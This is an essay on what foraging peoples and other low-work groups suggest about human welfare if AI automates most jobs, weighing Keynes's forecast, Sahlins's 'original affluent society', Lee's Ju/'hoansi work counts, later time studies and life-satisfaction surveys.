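# What Low-Work Societies Suggest About Human Welfare After Automation

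## The question, and the terms needed to judge the evidence

Most adults in industrial countries get their income, much of their social rank and a timetable for the week from a job. If artificial intelligence (AI) took over most economic work but people still received food, housing and other goods, they would lose the rank and timetable that their jobs gave them. Evidence can partly answer whether they would live well, because some groups live, or have lived, with little work. Foragers, who live mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing, are the best-known example. Others include the courtiers of Versailles, citizens of the Gulf oil states, members of American Indian nations that own casinos, and ultra-Orthodox men in Israel who study religious texts instead of taking jobs. Fieldworkers, historians and economists have written about all of them, though rarely with automation in mind.

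The supposition is that machines can do people's jobs and that people will still receive the goods they need. The second part deserves as much suspicion as the first, because a machine's ability to do a job doesn't guarantee that the person who used to do it will eat. But without those goods people would be poor, and we already know that poverty is bad. If the goods do arrive, the harder question is what else people lose with their work, and whether they can get it elsewhere.

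No AI system does most economic work yet, but AI systems are quickly getting closer. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. They found in October 2025 that the best AI agent matched the human result on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% on the index for the model of that name, released in November 2026. The index leaves out physical labour and work that requires dealing with other people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that even high scores on such tests would not mean that machines could take over whole digital professions.

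### Keynes's forecast

The British economist John Maynard Keynes gave the question its modern form in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He first tried out the argument in 1928, as a talk to several small societies, and expanded it into a lecture in June 1930, after the Depression had begun.

Keynes reckoned that if capital grows by 2% a year, a country will have about seven and a half times as much of it after a century, and that technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1% a year. He therefore expected the standard of living in what he called progressive countries to be between four and eight times higher by about 2030.

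Whether that would be enough depends on what people want. Keynes divided needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever the situation of those around them. They feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs puts them above other people. Growth can meet absolute needs but may never meet relative ones, because as everyone gets richer, it takes more to be above others. Keynes thought absolute needs were important enough, and close enough to being met, to conclude that the "economic problem" could be solved or nearly solved within a hundred years, provided there were no major wars or population increases.

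Keynes expected trouble at this point because human beings had evolved to struggle for subsistence, had trained themselves to strive, and might now have to drop those habits within a few decades. He asked whether the result would be a general "nervous breakdown", and offered two pieces of evidence. The first was well-to-do wives in England and the United States, whose wealth had taken away their traditional tasks and who had found nothing to replace them. The second was the rich at large, whom he called an "advance guard" scouting the promised land for everyone else. He thought most of them had failed disastrously, though he limited that judgment to people with an independent income and no "associations or duties or ties".

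Keynes thought that for ages to come everybody would need to do some work to be contented. He therefore proposed sharing the remaining work as widely as possible, and thought three hours a day, or a fifteen-hour week, would satisfy most people. He meant the fifteen hours more as a way to meet this need than as an estimate of how much work an abundant society would still require, which is how later writers often take it.

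Hours of work did not fall nearly that far. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls the prediction "far off the mark", which is fair about leisure. Keynes's own distinction suggests one reason. If people work largely for relative needs, producing more does not free them from work, because everyone else has more as well. The same reasoning applies to an economy run by machines, where abundance could end hunger but leave people competing for rank as much as before, though over different things.

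Keynes had much weaker evidence for his fear of a breakdown than for his arithmetic. He relied only on impressions of the English and American upper classes, with no survey or fieldwork. He also wrote very little about who would own the machines and nothing about what might happen to the political standing of people whose labour nobody needed.

### Two predictions

The hopeful prediction is that people freed from work live well once they get used to it. The anthropologist James Suzman used the example of foragers to argue for it in the New Statesman article *Automation may bring the realisation that we’re not hard-wired to work* (2018). His argument builds on Marshall Sahlins's much-disputed thesis that hunter-gatherers were "the original affluent society", with few wants and plenty of time. On this view, the drive to work is a habit that people acquired through farming and industry and could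 unlearn.

The gloomy prediction is that people without work lose their purpose, their rank and their political weight. The first two losses are familiar worries. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people without ordinary jobs, cites an American poll in which 67% of respondents agreed that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. The third loss is about bargaining power, the ability to win concessions by withholding something others need, such as labour, taxes or military service. Workers can strike, but people who live on a distribution have nothing to withhold, and whoever runs the distribution can change its terms. There is less direct evidence for this loss than for the other two. The review draws on research on financially dependent spouses, whose dependence is associated with less ability to leave an unhappy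 relationship and with trouble later if the support ends. This evidence is suggestive, but the relationship between spouses is very different from that between citizens and a state.

The two predictions do not quite contradict each other, because a population could be both cheerful and powerless. Several of the cases may fit that description.

Ordinary experience in rich countries doesn't settle the matter either. According to Chan and colleagues, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working after their win. This seems to support the pessimists, although lottery winners live among people with jobs and may keep theirs partly for that reason. Retirement suggests the opposite, since more than 90% of retirees in large American surveys are satisfied with their lives. But retirees have usually had a career first, and people don't think less of a seventy-year-old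 for not having a job. Neither group needs to work, but their circumstances differ so much that neither can represent people in general.

### What counts as work, and as living well

Required work is labour, paid or unpaid, that a person must do to keep an accepted standard of living, including cooking, tool-making and child care. A low-work society is a society, or a distinct group within one, whose adults have little required work or do little paid work. A person can meet one condition without the other. For example, a mother of five with no job may do required work all day. Work done by choice doesn't count as required, such as the gardening of a retired man who grows tomatoes because he likes them.

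The definition needs to be this broad because narrower ones mislead. In *Work/labour*, Folz and Smith (2024) observe that English speakers use "work" for a wide range of purposeful activity, including domestic and subsistence tasks, and tend to keep "labour" for toil done under necessity or compulsion. Other languages draw the distinctions differently, and in some societies work is not a separate domain from ritual or home life. Folz and Smith also report feminist anthropologists' complaint that women's domestic work has mattered greatly to economies but received little public value. Counting only the hours spent getting food will therefore make a people seem to have more leisure than they do, usually because the count leaves out work done by women.

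The phrase "accepted standard of living" also matters. People can have little required work because they produce a lot, because they want little, or because they have given up on wanting more. An outsider may find it hard to tell that resignation from contentment.

Researchers measure living well in at least three ways, which the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) treats as separate components of a single concept. Life satisfaction is a person's rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Mood, which specialists call affect, is how a person feels at a particular time, and surveys measure it best by asking about a short period such as the past day. A sense of purpose, or eudaimonia, is a person's feeling that what they do is worthwhile and meaningful, along with feelings of competence and autonomy.

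These measures can diverge, and work is one cause. Many people do not enjoy their jobs, and the unemployed have more time for leisure. Some studies reviewed by Chan and colleagues find that employed and unemployed people report about the same average mood, but that the unemployed are clearly less satisfied with their lives. An observer's report that a workless people laugh a great deal is therefore evidence about their mood, but it leaves open whether they are satisfied with their lives or have a sense of purpose.

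A further set of terms comes from Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist who studied an Austrian village after its textile factory closed in the Great Depression. Jahoda separated the manifest function of a job, which is earning a living, from five latent benefits that nobody designed it to provide. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, set them out as follows:

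- Time structure: the job imposes a rhythm on the day, the week and the year. People who have lived by such rhythms since kindergarten struggle to make their own, and the free hours turn into squandered days.
- Social contact: the job brings a person into regular touch with people outside the family.
- Collective purpose: the worker takes part in something larger than an individual life and feels useful to others. This is narrower than the sense of purpose in the surveys, which a person can get from a wholly private pursuit.
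- Status: others value the worker, and almost any job earns more respect than unemployment does.
- Activity: the job sets goals from outside, without which, Jahoda assumed, people tend towards idleness.

Jahoda's strongest claim was that in modern societies only employment supplies all five reliably enough to keep people well, and that hobbies and volunteering are partial substitutes at best. Tests support much of the theory but leave some doubt about groups such as homemakers. Her view of the underlying needs matters more for low-work societies. As Paul and colleagues read her, she thought people in pre-modern societies had these needs too. Foragers have no employers, so if they have social contact, status and a daily routine, something other than a job must be providing these things, and it is worth finding out what.

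### Five questions to ask of each case

Groups with little work differ in so many ways that we would learn little by comparing only their happiness. We can use five questions to identify the differences most likely to matter.

1. Who produces the goods? A forager band feeds itself. An aristocracy lives on the labour of tenants and servants, so an account of its pleasures covers only the fortunate part of the society. Machines would make a third arrangement, with no human workers to exploit and none to depend on.
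2. Who controls the supply? People who can walk out and find their own food are in a different position from people who must wait for a payment, even if both eat equally well.
3. Is everyone without work, or only some? Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people can become happier on reaching retirement age, with no change in income or routine. What changes is the standard that others hold them to. Keynes, too, expected the critical difference to come only when freedom from economic need had become general.
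4. Did they choose it? Between 20% and 30% of retirees in the research that Chan and colleagues review regard their retirement as forced, and across several countries they report worse physical and mental health than those who left willingly, even after researchers allow for earlier differences in health and income.
5. What else earns respect? A society may honour hunting, scholarship, generosity, good manners or war. If it honours only earning, people who do not earn will feel it. Volunteering offers a small clue: among older adults its benefits show up at about an hour a week, and they are stronger when the volunteers feel appreciated.

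The answers tend to go together. A people moved onto government rations has usually lost its land, its independence and its former ways of winning respect within the same few years, so no comparison can measure exactly how much of the damage each loss caused. At best, cases that share one answer but differ on the others will have similar results.

### What fieldwork can and cannot measure

Much of the evidence comes from ethnography. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes ethnography's method as participant-observation, in which a researcher lives for a long time among the people under study, without a fixed hypothesis to test. The text that the researcher writes afterwards is also called an ethnography.

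An ethnographer can record what people do all day, which often differs from what they tell a visitor they do. Ethnographers who stay a long time also learn who shares with whom, whom people admire, and what they themselves regard as work. What people regard as work affects any count of their working hours. Folz and Smith describe the *chuqu*, festive work parties among Aymara-speaking peasants in highland Bolivia in the 1970s, at which households helped each other farm, with good food, drink and music. Someone filling in a time diary would have to enter the afternoon as either work or leisure.

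The weaknesses are just as plain. The sample is typically one village or a few camps during one period, seldom with a comparison group. A single observer decides what to record. Long fieldwork deepens understanding, but according to Oxford University Press' *Ethnography*, it does not guarantee against bias. Bronislaw Malinowski, one of the founders of the method, wrote in great detail about gardening in the Trobriand Islands of the western Pacific, but Folz and Smith point out that his books obscured the effects of labour migration there. Someone who read only Malinowski could conclude that the colonial economy had barely affected the islanders' working lives.

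Ethnographers also rarely produce satisfaction scores. By 2023 close to 90% of OECD countries were collecting life-satisfaction data in national surveys, so researchers can compare recent cases in rich countries numerically. For foragers in the 1960s, or for a royal court, a reader has to infer contentment from how much people quarrelled, drank, joked or tried to leave. The observer's hopes can easily bias such inferences. Folz and Smith pass on a warning from the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow against romanticising small-scale societies. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and see only ruin among people on welfare. The best check is a second fieldworker's count of the same thing by different rules, and some of these peoples have been studied that way.

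## How much foragers work and how well they live

Most of what people now believe about foragers' leisure goes back to Marshall Sahlins, who first called foragers "the original affluent society" at the 1966 conference "Man the Hunter". Until then, anthropologists had mostly thought that foragers worked from dawn to dusk just to stay alive.

In *The Original Affluent Society* (1972), the essay that grew out of this remark, Sahlins calls a society affluent if its people can easily satisfy all their material wants, whether by producing a lot or by wanting little. He thought foragers had taken the "Zen road" of wanting few things, which they could get with simple tools. They also had a practical reason to want little, because they moved camp often and had to carry whatever they owned. Sahlins concluded that Stone Age techniques could easily solve what Keynes had called the "economic problem".

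Sahlins took his numbers mainly from two studies. In one of them, Frederick McCarthy and Margaret McArthur recorded how the adults in a few small Aboriginal camps spent their days during a 1948 expedition to Arnhem Land in northern Australia. They watched six men and three women at Fish Creek, an inland camp, for fourteen days, and four men, four women and five children at Hemple Bay, a coastal camp, for seven. The adults spent just under four hours a day on food at Fish Creek and a little over five at Hemple Bay, including preparing food and repairing weapons. They slept or talked through much of the rest of the day. One man at Fish Creek, Wilira, never went hunting with the others. He mended spears and made pipes, and otherwise mostly talked, ate and slept.

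Sahlins admitted that this evidence was thin. The observations were brief, metal tools may have sped up the work, and the hunters were probably less skilled than their ancestors. The critic David Kaplan recounts in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000) that the researchers had picked up the nine adults of Fish Creek at a mission station and persuaded them to live off the land. By the fifth day several of the men were so tired of the diet that they walked to the settlement of Oenpelli for flour and rice, and apparently somebody had to talk them out of eating it. The group also had no children to feed. I would not put much weight on the group's work hours, so the case for forager leisure depends heavily on the other study.

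### What Richard Lee counted

The anthropologist Richard Lee worked among the Ju/'hoansi, a San people of the northern Kalahari whom older books call the !Kung or the Bushmen. On his first full day there, his neighbours told him they were hungry and asked for a ride in his truck to a distant grove of mongongo nuts, their most important plant food. In two hours each woman gathered enough to feed one person for ten days. The truck had also saved them about six hours of walking (Lee 2013, *The Dobe Ju/'hoansi*). Lee decided to find out how hard they worked without a truck.

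From 6 July to 2 August 1964, Lee kept a diary of one camp at the Dobe waterhole, which held 31 people on an average night. At sunrise and sunset he checked what each of them was doing that day, and he monitored the food they brought back. The adults spent 199 of their 562 person-days getting food, or roughly two and a half days a week each.

Comparing this with an industrial working week requires converting the days into hours. Sahlins assumed a working day of about six hours and arrived at a week of about fifteen hours, the same length Keynes proposed for his grandchildren. Lee gives about twenty hours in one place and 17.1 in his table. The 17.1 figure fits an eight-hour day for men, who worked 2.7 days a week, and a six-hour day for women, who worked 2.1. All these estimates come from the same four weeks in the same camp.

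None of them includes the work that people must do between finding food and eating it. Cracking nuts alone takes about an hour per person per day. Somebody also has to butcher the meat, fetch water and firewood, cook, and clear the living space. The Ju/'hoansi used 28 kinds of tools and devices, wore leather clothes that they made from hides, and built their own huts. Lee estimated the time for these tasks too:

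| Hours per week | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting food | 21.6 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| Making and mending tools | 7.5 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Housework, including preparing food | 15.4 | 22.4 | 18.9 |
| Total | 44.5 | 40.1 | 42.3 |

The Ju/'hoansi worked 17 hours a week if we count only getting food, and 42 if we count their other work too. The narrow count understates women's work the most, because they spent less than a third of their working time getting food.

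Lee fairly replied that if we add housework to the foragers' week, we must add it to ours as well. He cites research that North American wage-earners, especially those with many children, spend up to 40 hours a week on housework and shopping on top of their jobs. On that comparison the Ju/'hoansi still work much less than the wage-earners, though they have more than a little work to do.

Even the total of 42 hours leaves out child care. Lee reports in *Politics, sexual and non-sexual, in an egalitarian society* that women did more than 90% of the care of young children. In the table, men work 4.4 hours a week more than women, so if women did 38 minutes a day more child care than men, the difference would disappear. It's hard to know how much to add, because mothers gathered and prepared food while carrying a child, and a simple sum would count those hours twice.

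An adult at Dobe therefore did more than forty hours of required work a week. This matters for the hopeful prediction about automation, because people often cite the Ju/'hoansi as proof that humans can flourish with almost no work. They are better evidence that people can live without employers, fixed hours or having to work on days when they already have enough food.

Lee's diary covered only one month. He describes July as neither the best nor the worst time of year, but Kaplan quotes Lee's doctoral dissertation on three lean months at the end of the dry season, when people had to work harder or eat worse food. In June 1964 the gatherers walked 9 to 14 kilometres round trip to the nut groves, and by August they were walking 19. However, Sahlins notes that Lee did this research during one of the worst droughts in the region's history, so people may have had an easier time in ordinary years.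 Another anthropologist, Patricia Draper, studied seven camps about 70 miles further south in 1969 and found that people spent an average of 2.3 days a week getting food, almost exactly Lee's result. I think the count of days is fairly reliable, but the conversion into hours and the estimates for housework are less so.

### Later counts

Other fieldworkers soon ran into the same problem of definition. According to Kaplan, Kristen Hawkes and James O'Connell were surprised to find that the Alyawarra, foragers in the central Australian desert, needed two to five times as long to feed themselves as the Ju/'hoansi, who had similar tools and surroundings. But Hawkes and O'Connell had counted the time spent processing food, which Lee's figure for getting food left out.

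The obvious remedy is to use one definition of work everywhere. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019) applies a definition that includes housework, food preparation and child care to records that anthropologists collected in eight small societies between 1972 and 1987. The fieldworkers used spot checks, in which they visited a randomly chosen person at a random time of day and recorded what that person was doing at that moment. This method doesn't rely on memory, and it catches brief tasks, such as a quarter-hour of sweeping or mending, that an observer might otherwise miss. The data comprise 45,019 observations of 863 adults.

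Bhui and colleagues estimate that men who did no commercial work (wage labour, cash crops, trade and making things for sale) worked about 45 to 47 hours a week, and that women who did none worked about 53. Men who did only commercial work worked another 10 to 15 hours, depending on whether learning and schooling count as commercial, while women's hours barely differed. The results were similar when the researchers added national surveys from 14 industrial countries. Commercial work was associated with an increase of 10 or 11 hours for men, from a base of 46, and little or no increase for women, from a base of 54.

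The study does not claim that markets cause men to work more. Few people in the small societies worked mainly for the market, so there is little data on those who did. The observers also worked only by day and could have missed up to four hours of work a week. Still, the results partly support Sahlins, because men with little involvement in markets do seem to work less than men in industrial countries. But they work far more than the three to five hours a day that he reported for getting food, and women in these societies don't seem to work less than women in industrial countries.

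However, the averages of 45 and 53 hours come mostly from people who were not foragers. Only one of the eight societies, the Efe of the Ituri Forest in what was then Zaire, lived mainly by foraging, and it supplied 43 of the 863 people. The rest were herders, farmers and gardeners, some of whom also hunted. The Efe worked less than all but one of the other groups. Their hours therefore support Sahlins's view better than the averages his critics quote, although one small group is limited evidence.

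Sahlins's comparison of foragers with farmers may have been better supported. He noted that the Hanunóo, who farm in the Philippines, spent about 1,200 hours a year on cultivation alone, not counting cooking or feeding animals. Bhui and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Mark Dyble and others of the Agta, a traditionally foraging people in the Philippines, some of whom now also farm. Dyble's group found that Agta who did more agricultural work had less leisure. Comparing members of one people avoids many of the differences in climate, custom and method that complicate comparisons between continents. However, people may take up farm work when they are already short of food or money.

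Hours worked are also a poor measure of effort. When Bhui and colleagues applied standard estimates of the energy that different activities use, they found that people in highly commercial work spent more time working but did not necessarily use more energy. Men who lived by subsistence may have used the most. Carrying 40 pounds of nuts home through the sand takes much more effort than sitting at a desk for the same time, and even a short week of it could leave a person in need of a long rest.

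### Whether foragers want little

Sahlins's more original claim was that foragers wanted little. He had almost no direct evidence about what they wanted. He inferred this claim from the fact that they stopped working when they could have got more.

That inference can be tested against how hunters behave. If hunters want only a fixed amount of meat, the better ones will get it sooner and go home earlier. But if extra meat keeps bringing them allies, favours or the interest of women, better hunters have more reason to stay out, because they get more meat per hour. *How Much Is Enough?* (Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues, 1985) compared these predictions using records of the Ache of eastern Paraguay. The Ache had lived at a mission settlement since 1978 but still went on foraging trips that lasted weeks, and the researchers went with them.

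On days without rain, 27 Ache men hunted for an average of 6.9 hours, and the better hunters tended to hunt longer. The correlation between a man's success per hour and his hours of hunting was 0.64. Among seven hunters in Lee's records from Dobe, the correlation between success and the number of days hunted was 0.54. Another four men at Dobe did not hunt.

Other tests gave less clear results. Ache men with shotguns got about three times as much meat per hour as men with bows, yet hunted only slightly longer, and chance could explain the difference. A man hunting for a fixed amount of meat would have gone home much earlier. Among the Yanomamo of Amazonia, however, better hunters hunted less, as Sahlins would expect. Hawkes and colleagues suggest that these men had reason to hurry home because rivals and enemies threatened their families, and that as gardeners they had other valuable uses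 for their time, but they had not tested this explanation. Their study makes it hard to believe that foragers in general work to a fixed quota. It covers only dry days on foraging trips, so it can't be used to work out a normal Ache working week.

Foragers may have other reasons to stop working. In many bands people ask for a share of whatever a hunter brings home, so someone who works harder may just end up feeding more of his neighbours. A camp also soon uses up the best food nearby, so each extra hour yields less.

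Evidence about possessions supports the same conclusion. Sahlins based his picture of people content with a few homemade things on the work of Lorna Marshall, who had studied the !Kung of Nyae Nyae, next to Dobe. But in the passage he quotes, Marshall also predicted that the !Kung would "need and want more" as they met more Europeans. Kaplan cites later fieldworkers who found this. Polly Wiessner reported that residents of /Xai/xai, another Ju/'hoan settlement, greatly desired beads, shoes and watches, and Jon Altman wrote that Australian foragers had apparently insatiable demands for rifles, vehicles and televisions. The Ju/'hoansi of the 1950s seem to have wanted little partly because few goods were available and they had no way to carry them. People in a rich country who lose their jobs to machines will have room for possessions and will have seen them advertised.

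I find the Murngin of eastern Arnhem Land, whom Sahlins himself discusses, the most interesting exception. They had no more trouble getting food than other foragers, yet the anthropologist Donald Thomson saw "no idleness" among them apart from very young children. They were busy with ceremonial exchange, in which people gained prestige through craftsmanship and trade. Sahlins wondered whether other foragers had once had similar ceremonies and lost them early in the colonial period. If so, colonisation had already destroyed much of what people used to do with their time in some of the camps that made foragers famous for leisure. The Murngin example also suggests that Keynes's relative needs, which people satisfy by rising above others, do not depend on farming or factories.

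### Hunger, early death and forced idleness

Kaplan's essay is the best-known collection of objections to forager affluence. Much of it concerns health. The demographer Nancy Howell, who spent two years with the Ju/'hoansi, said they were very thin and complained of hunger year-round. She thought hunger contributed to many deaths from infections and parasites, though hardly anyone simply starved. Marshall said the people she knew worried constantly about food. The anthropologist Melvin Konner said that half of the children died and that life expectancy at birth was about thirty years, and he found it strange to call such a society affluent.

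Lee, however, had evidence that the Ju/'hoansi ate enough. He calculated that the food in his July diary supplied 2,355 calories per person per day, which he thought more than enough. In 1968 and 1969 he and Howell weighed 201 people three times to see whether they lost weight in the hard season. Weights held steady from July to October, then fell by January, by 0.7% at Dobe and a neighbouring waterhole and by 2.3% at /Xai/xai. Lee says losses of 6% or more were common elsewhere in Africa. He blamed Western standards of height and weight for much of the alarm, but he came to accept that poor feeding in childhood might help explain why the Ju/'hoansi were small. Those who grew up at cattle posts, on milk and grain, were noticeably taller.

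These findings are compatible, because a people can keep a steady weight through the year and still be thin and hungry throughout it. I think Kaplan is right that "affluent" is a poor word for this, but he is not always fair to Sahlins. He says the essay never presents famines and droughts as recurrent difficulties, but Sahlins quotes a Jesuit's account of a famine among the Montagnais of Canada and concedes that foragers in extreme environments periodically suffer. Sahlins also mentions, with startling coolness, that mobile foragers sometimes killed infants and old people who could not keep up.

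The hunger and child deaths among foragers mainly reflect a lack of food reserves and modern medicine. An automated economy could presumably provide both, and the hunger and deaths don't show that free time is bad for people. Kaplan's points about idleness are more relevant to people who might stop working because machines do their work, since they concern the free time itself.

The G/wi, another San people, rest in the shade from about ten in the morning until four in the afternoon for much of the year. Unshaded temperatures there can reach 60°C, and anyone who went out for long would risk heatstroke, but an observer would record those six hours as leisure. In 1974, high winds destroyed most of the mongongo crop around /Xai/xai and heavy rains scattered the game. By August the people there had stopped foraging because, they said, there was nothing worth hunting or gathering. Wiessner watched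 them lounge, chat and mend their tools. They were short of food, though from outside their days looked just like the life that Sahlins admired.

Some of the Ju/'hoansi's free time was arguably work. They visited relatives in other camps, gave gifts and discussed who owed what to whom, and they relied on these relationships when food ran short. Wiessner estimated that counting such activity could turn a 14-hour week into a 40-hour one. That surely counts too much as work, since by the same standard most people's evenings with friends would be work too. But the estimate is a good reason not to treat all the time they didn't spend getting food as idle.

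These criticisms don't disprove the leisure. Howell, who stressed that people went hungry, also saw "a great deal of leisure" in camp even at the worst time of year. Several specialists whom Kaplan quotes, including Alan Barnard, James Woodburn and Elizabeth Cashdan, knew the criticisms and still thought Sahlins was right about many foragers on the central point, which they took to be that the search for food is intermittent and leaves a lot of free time. That claim holds up much better than the claims that foragers were well fed and that they had chosen free time over goods.

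### How isolated were the Ju/'hoansi?

In a separate debate in the 1980s, the anthropologist Edwin Wilmsen and the archaeologist James Denbow argued that the San of the Kalahari had traded with herders, and worked for them, over many centuries. They argued that the foragers Lee met in the 1960s were largely poor people at the bottom of a regional economy, and that some had foraged only since losing their cattle. If they are right, it is misleading to call these foragers either "original" or "affluent".

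Lee and Jacqueline Solway replied in 1990 that outsiders had reached different parts of the Kalahari at different times, and that people can trade with their neighbours for generations without depending on them. Lee also cites archaeological evidence that the campsites the Ju/'hoansi left in the 1960s closely resembled local forager sites that were 100 to 500 years old.

Lee's own census partly supports each side. In 1968 about 70% of the Ju/'hoansi around Dobe lived in camps, most of which fed themselves by hunting and gathering, though several kept cattle or grew crops. The other 30% lived in groups attached to the cattle posts of Black herders, on whom they depended for milk, meat and grain. Metal had been available in the area since the 1880s, but only one man in 151 owned a gun and hunted with it.

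The dispute matters most for the question of how humans lived in the Stone Age, where the critics have a strong case for caution. It matters less for whether people with free time live well, because the history behind Lee's observations doesn't change what he saw. But it does affect how we should explain the free time. A family that can get milk from a herder in a bad year can rest more than a family with no such neighbour. And people who forage because they have lost their herds have not chosen a life of few wants.

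Sahlins notes that the farming neighbours of the Ju/'hoansi turned to wild food when drought ruined their crops. Wild food could fail too. Lee had once quoted a Ju/'hoan man who asked why anyone should plant when there were so many mongongo nuts in the world, but the mongongo trees failed in 1979, and by September the drought was so serious that the government had to provide food relief. The nuts were plentiful the next year, but Wilmsen reports that people hardly touched them because most preferred maize meal, which others were now supplying.

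### Life satisfaction in small societies

Counts of hours and calories don't measure what people thought of their lives. No one asked the Ju/'hoansi in 1964 to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but researchers have since asked people in other small societies to do so.

*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey. Interviewers questioned 2,966 people in 18 countries, at 19 rural sites where people depend heavily on nature for a living. Only 64% of the households had received any cash during the study, and estimated annual incomes at most sites were below $1,000 a person. The average life satisfaction rating was 6.8. Four sites averaged more than 8, as high as in the richest countries, and the lowest averaged 5.1.

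In the Gallup World Poll's 2022 figures, no country with a national income below $4,500 a person averaged more than 5.5. But Gallup asks people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder, while Galbraith and colleagues asked directly how satisfied people were, which produces higher numbers. The difference averages about one point in the latest surveys that allow a comparison. Subtracting one point from 6.8 leaves 5.8, only slightly above the highest average among Gallup's poor countries. This difference tends to be larger where incomes are low, so one point may be too small a correction.

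Richer households in the survey were still somewhat more satisfied, but wealth alone explained only about 5% of the variation between individuals. Adding the village a person lived in raised this to 35%. The survey could not show what about the villages made the difference, though Galbraith and colleagues suspect social support, trust and contact with nature, which other studies have linked to satisfaction.

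This is encouraging evidence that people can be content without much money, but it is weak evidence about foragers or leisure. The sites came from a project on local knowledge of climate change that deliberately covered farming, fishing, herding and foraging, and the average of 6.8 combines them all. The survey also measured assets, not hours of work. Many of these people were poor farmers and herders who, judging by the spot checks in other small societies, may well have worked as long as office workers, in which case their high scores are not evidence about life without work.

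There are also doubts about the numbers. Some of the people interviewed rarely use numerical scales. Galbraith and colleagues found that visual aids and worked examples made no significant difference to the answers. This makes the scores more credible, but it can't show that a 7 means the same thing in a fishing village as in Denmark. High scores aren't universal either. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found average satisfaction only slightly above neutral. According to the study, people express happiness differently in different cultures, and surveys of this kind risk imposing Western ideas of it. When asked to explain their ratings, people in all three societies mentioned health and, less often, social life. Many who said they were satisfied gave no detailed reason.

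## Equal and unequal foragers: the Ju/'hoansi and the Northwest Coast

The Ju/'hoansi had no rich families, no chiefs with real authority and nobody who could make another adult work. Free time alone doesn't explain this equality, even if people who can feed themselves have little reason to obey anyone. Foragers on the Northwest Coast of North America, from southern Alaska to Oregon, dried and stored enough fish to spend much of the winter on ceremonies, but they had hereditary nobles and slaves.

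The anthropologist James Woodburn, who worked among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, thought that equality among foragers depended on how soon they ate what they worked for. *Egalitarian Societies* (1982) contrasts two kinds of economy. In an immediate-return economy, people eat what they hunt or gather the same day or within a few days, and use tools they can easily replace. In a delayed-return economy, people hold rights over assets that yield a return later, such as boats, fish traps, beehives and stores of dried food. In some societies men also hold rights over female relatives, whom they give to other men in marriage, and Woodburn counts these rights as delayed-return assets too.

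The delay affects politics because someone who builds a fish trap or fills a storehouse needs others to help with the work, protect the result and respect their ownership of it. These needs tie people to particular partners and patrons. The Ju/'hoansi and the Hadza have immediate-return economies, in which no adult has to rely on any particular person for food. Nearly all other societies have delayed-return economies, since farmers and herders must wait months or years for a yield.

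An immediate-return economy doesn't make people equal by itself. Woodburn notes that a small proportion of Hadza and Ju/'hoan men kill most of the large animals. Kristen Hawkes adds, in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies*, that male great apes of every species form dominance hierarchies without having any wealth, so a lack of wealth can't explain a lack of hierarchy. Something has to stop good hunters and strong men from turning their advantages into power.

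### How the Ju/'hoansi and Hadza keep each other equal

A large kill is a hunter's most obvious opportunity to gain rank, because it gives him far more meat than his family can eat. But custom requires him to be modest about it. A Hadza hunter returns to camp, sits down quietly with the other men and lets them notice the blood on his arrow. A Ju/'hoan hunter plays down his kill, and his neighbours still insult the meat.

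Lee learned about this custom when he bought a huge ox for his neighbours' Christmas feast. They told him it was a bag of bones that would leave everyone hungry, but when they butchered it they found plenty of fat. A Ju/'hoan man explained that a hunter who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of other people as his servants, so the others call his meat worthless to make him gentle.

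The Ju/'hoansi also separate killing an animal from handing out its meat. Hunters use each other's arrows, and according to *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025), the person who lent the arrow may be the one who divides the animal. The best hunter therefore does not always get to hand out the meat. Dividing it is not much of a privilege either. Among the Mbuti, foragers of the Congo rainforest, people often quarrel over divisions they consider dishonest.

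Much of the sharing among the Ju/'hoansi is demand sharing, in which people give because others ask and refusing is hard, rather than offering unprompted. They call someone who refuses "far-hearted" and may press that person to give until it becomes a hardship.

A recent experiment with the Hadza suggests how much demands matter to sharing. As Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) explains, researchers often study fairness by giving a player tokens and asking how many they will give away. Foragers often keep more in these games than Americans or Europeans do, which is surprising because foragers are known for sharing. The anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes and his colleagues therefore let Hadza players take tokens from their partners as well as give them away.

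Among players who started with more than their partners, 40.9% gave some away, while 30% took even more. Among those who started with less, 58.8% took from their partners, often more than they needed to equalize the shares. Taking everything was the most common single choice in both conditions. The average result was roughly equal only when the player had started with less, so players could produce equality without preferring it. This fits what anthropologists see in camp, where anyone with a lot of meat faces many people who have little.

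Demand sharing applies to some goods more than others. Stibbard-Hawkes found that the Hadza expect people to share hunted meat but think differently about cash and grain. Hadza with more exposure to markets and farming over the previous decade were also slightly more willing to accept unequal outcomes. The custom may therefore not extend to a new kind of income, even among people who practise it every day.

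Other customs keep tools and ornaments moving from person to person. In large camps, Hadza men spend far more time gambling than getting food. They bet metal-headed arrows, knives, axes, beads and pipes, so a man who collects them is likely to lose them, and whoever wins them owes nobody a favour. A man may not stake his hunting bow, his leather bag or his plain wooden arrows for small game, so he can still feed and protect himself after a run of bad luck. The Ju/'hoansi instead exchange gifts in a system they call *hxaro*. Wiessner found that in the early 1970s the average person had 16 exchange partners and spent more than three months a year living in their camps.

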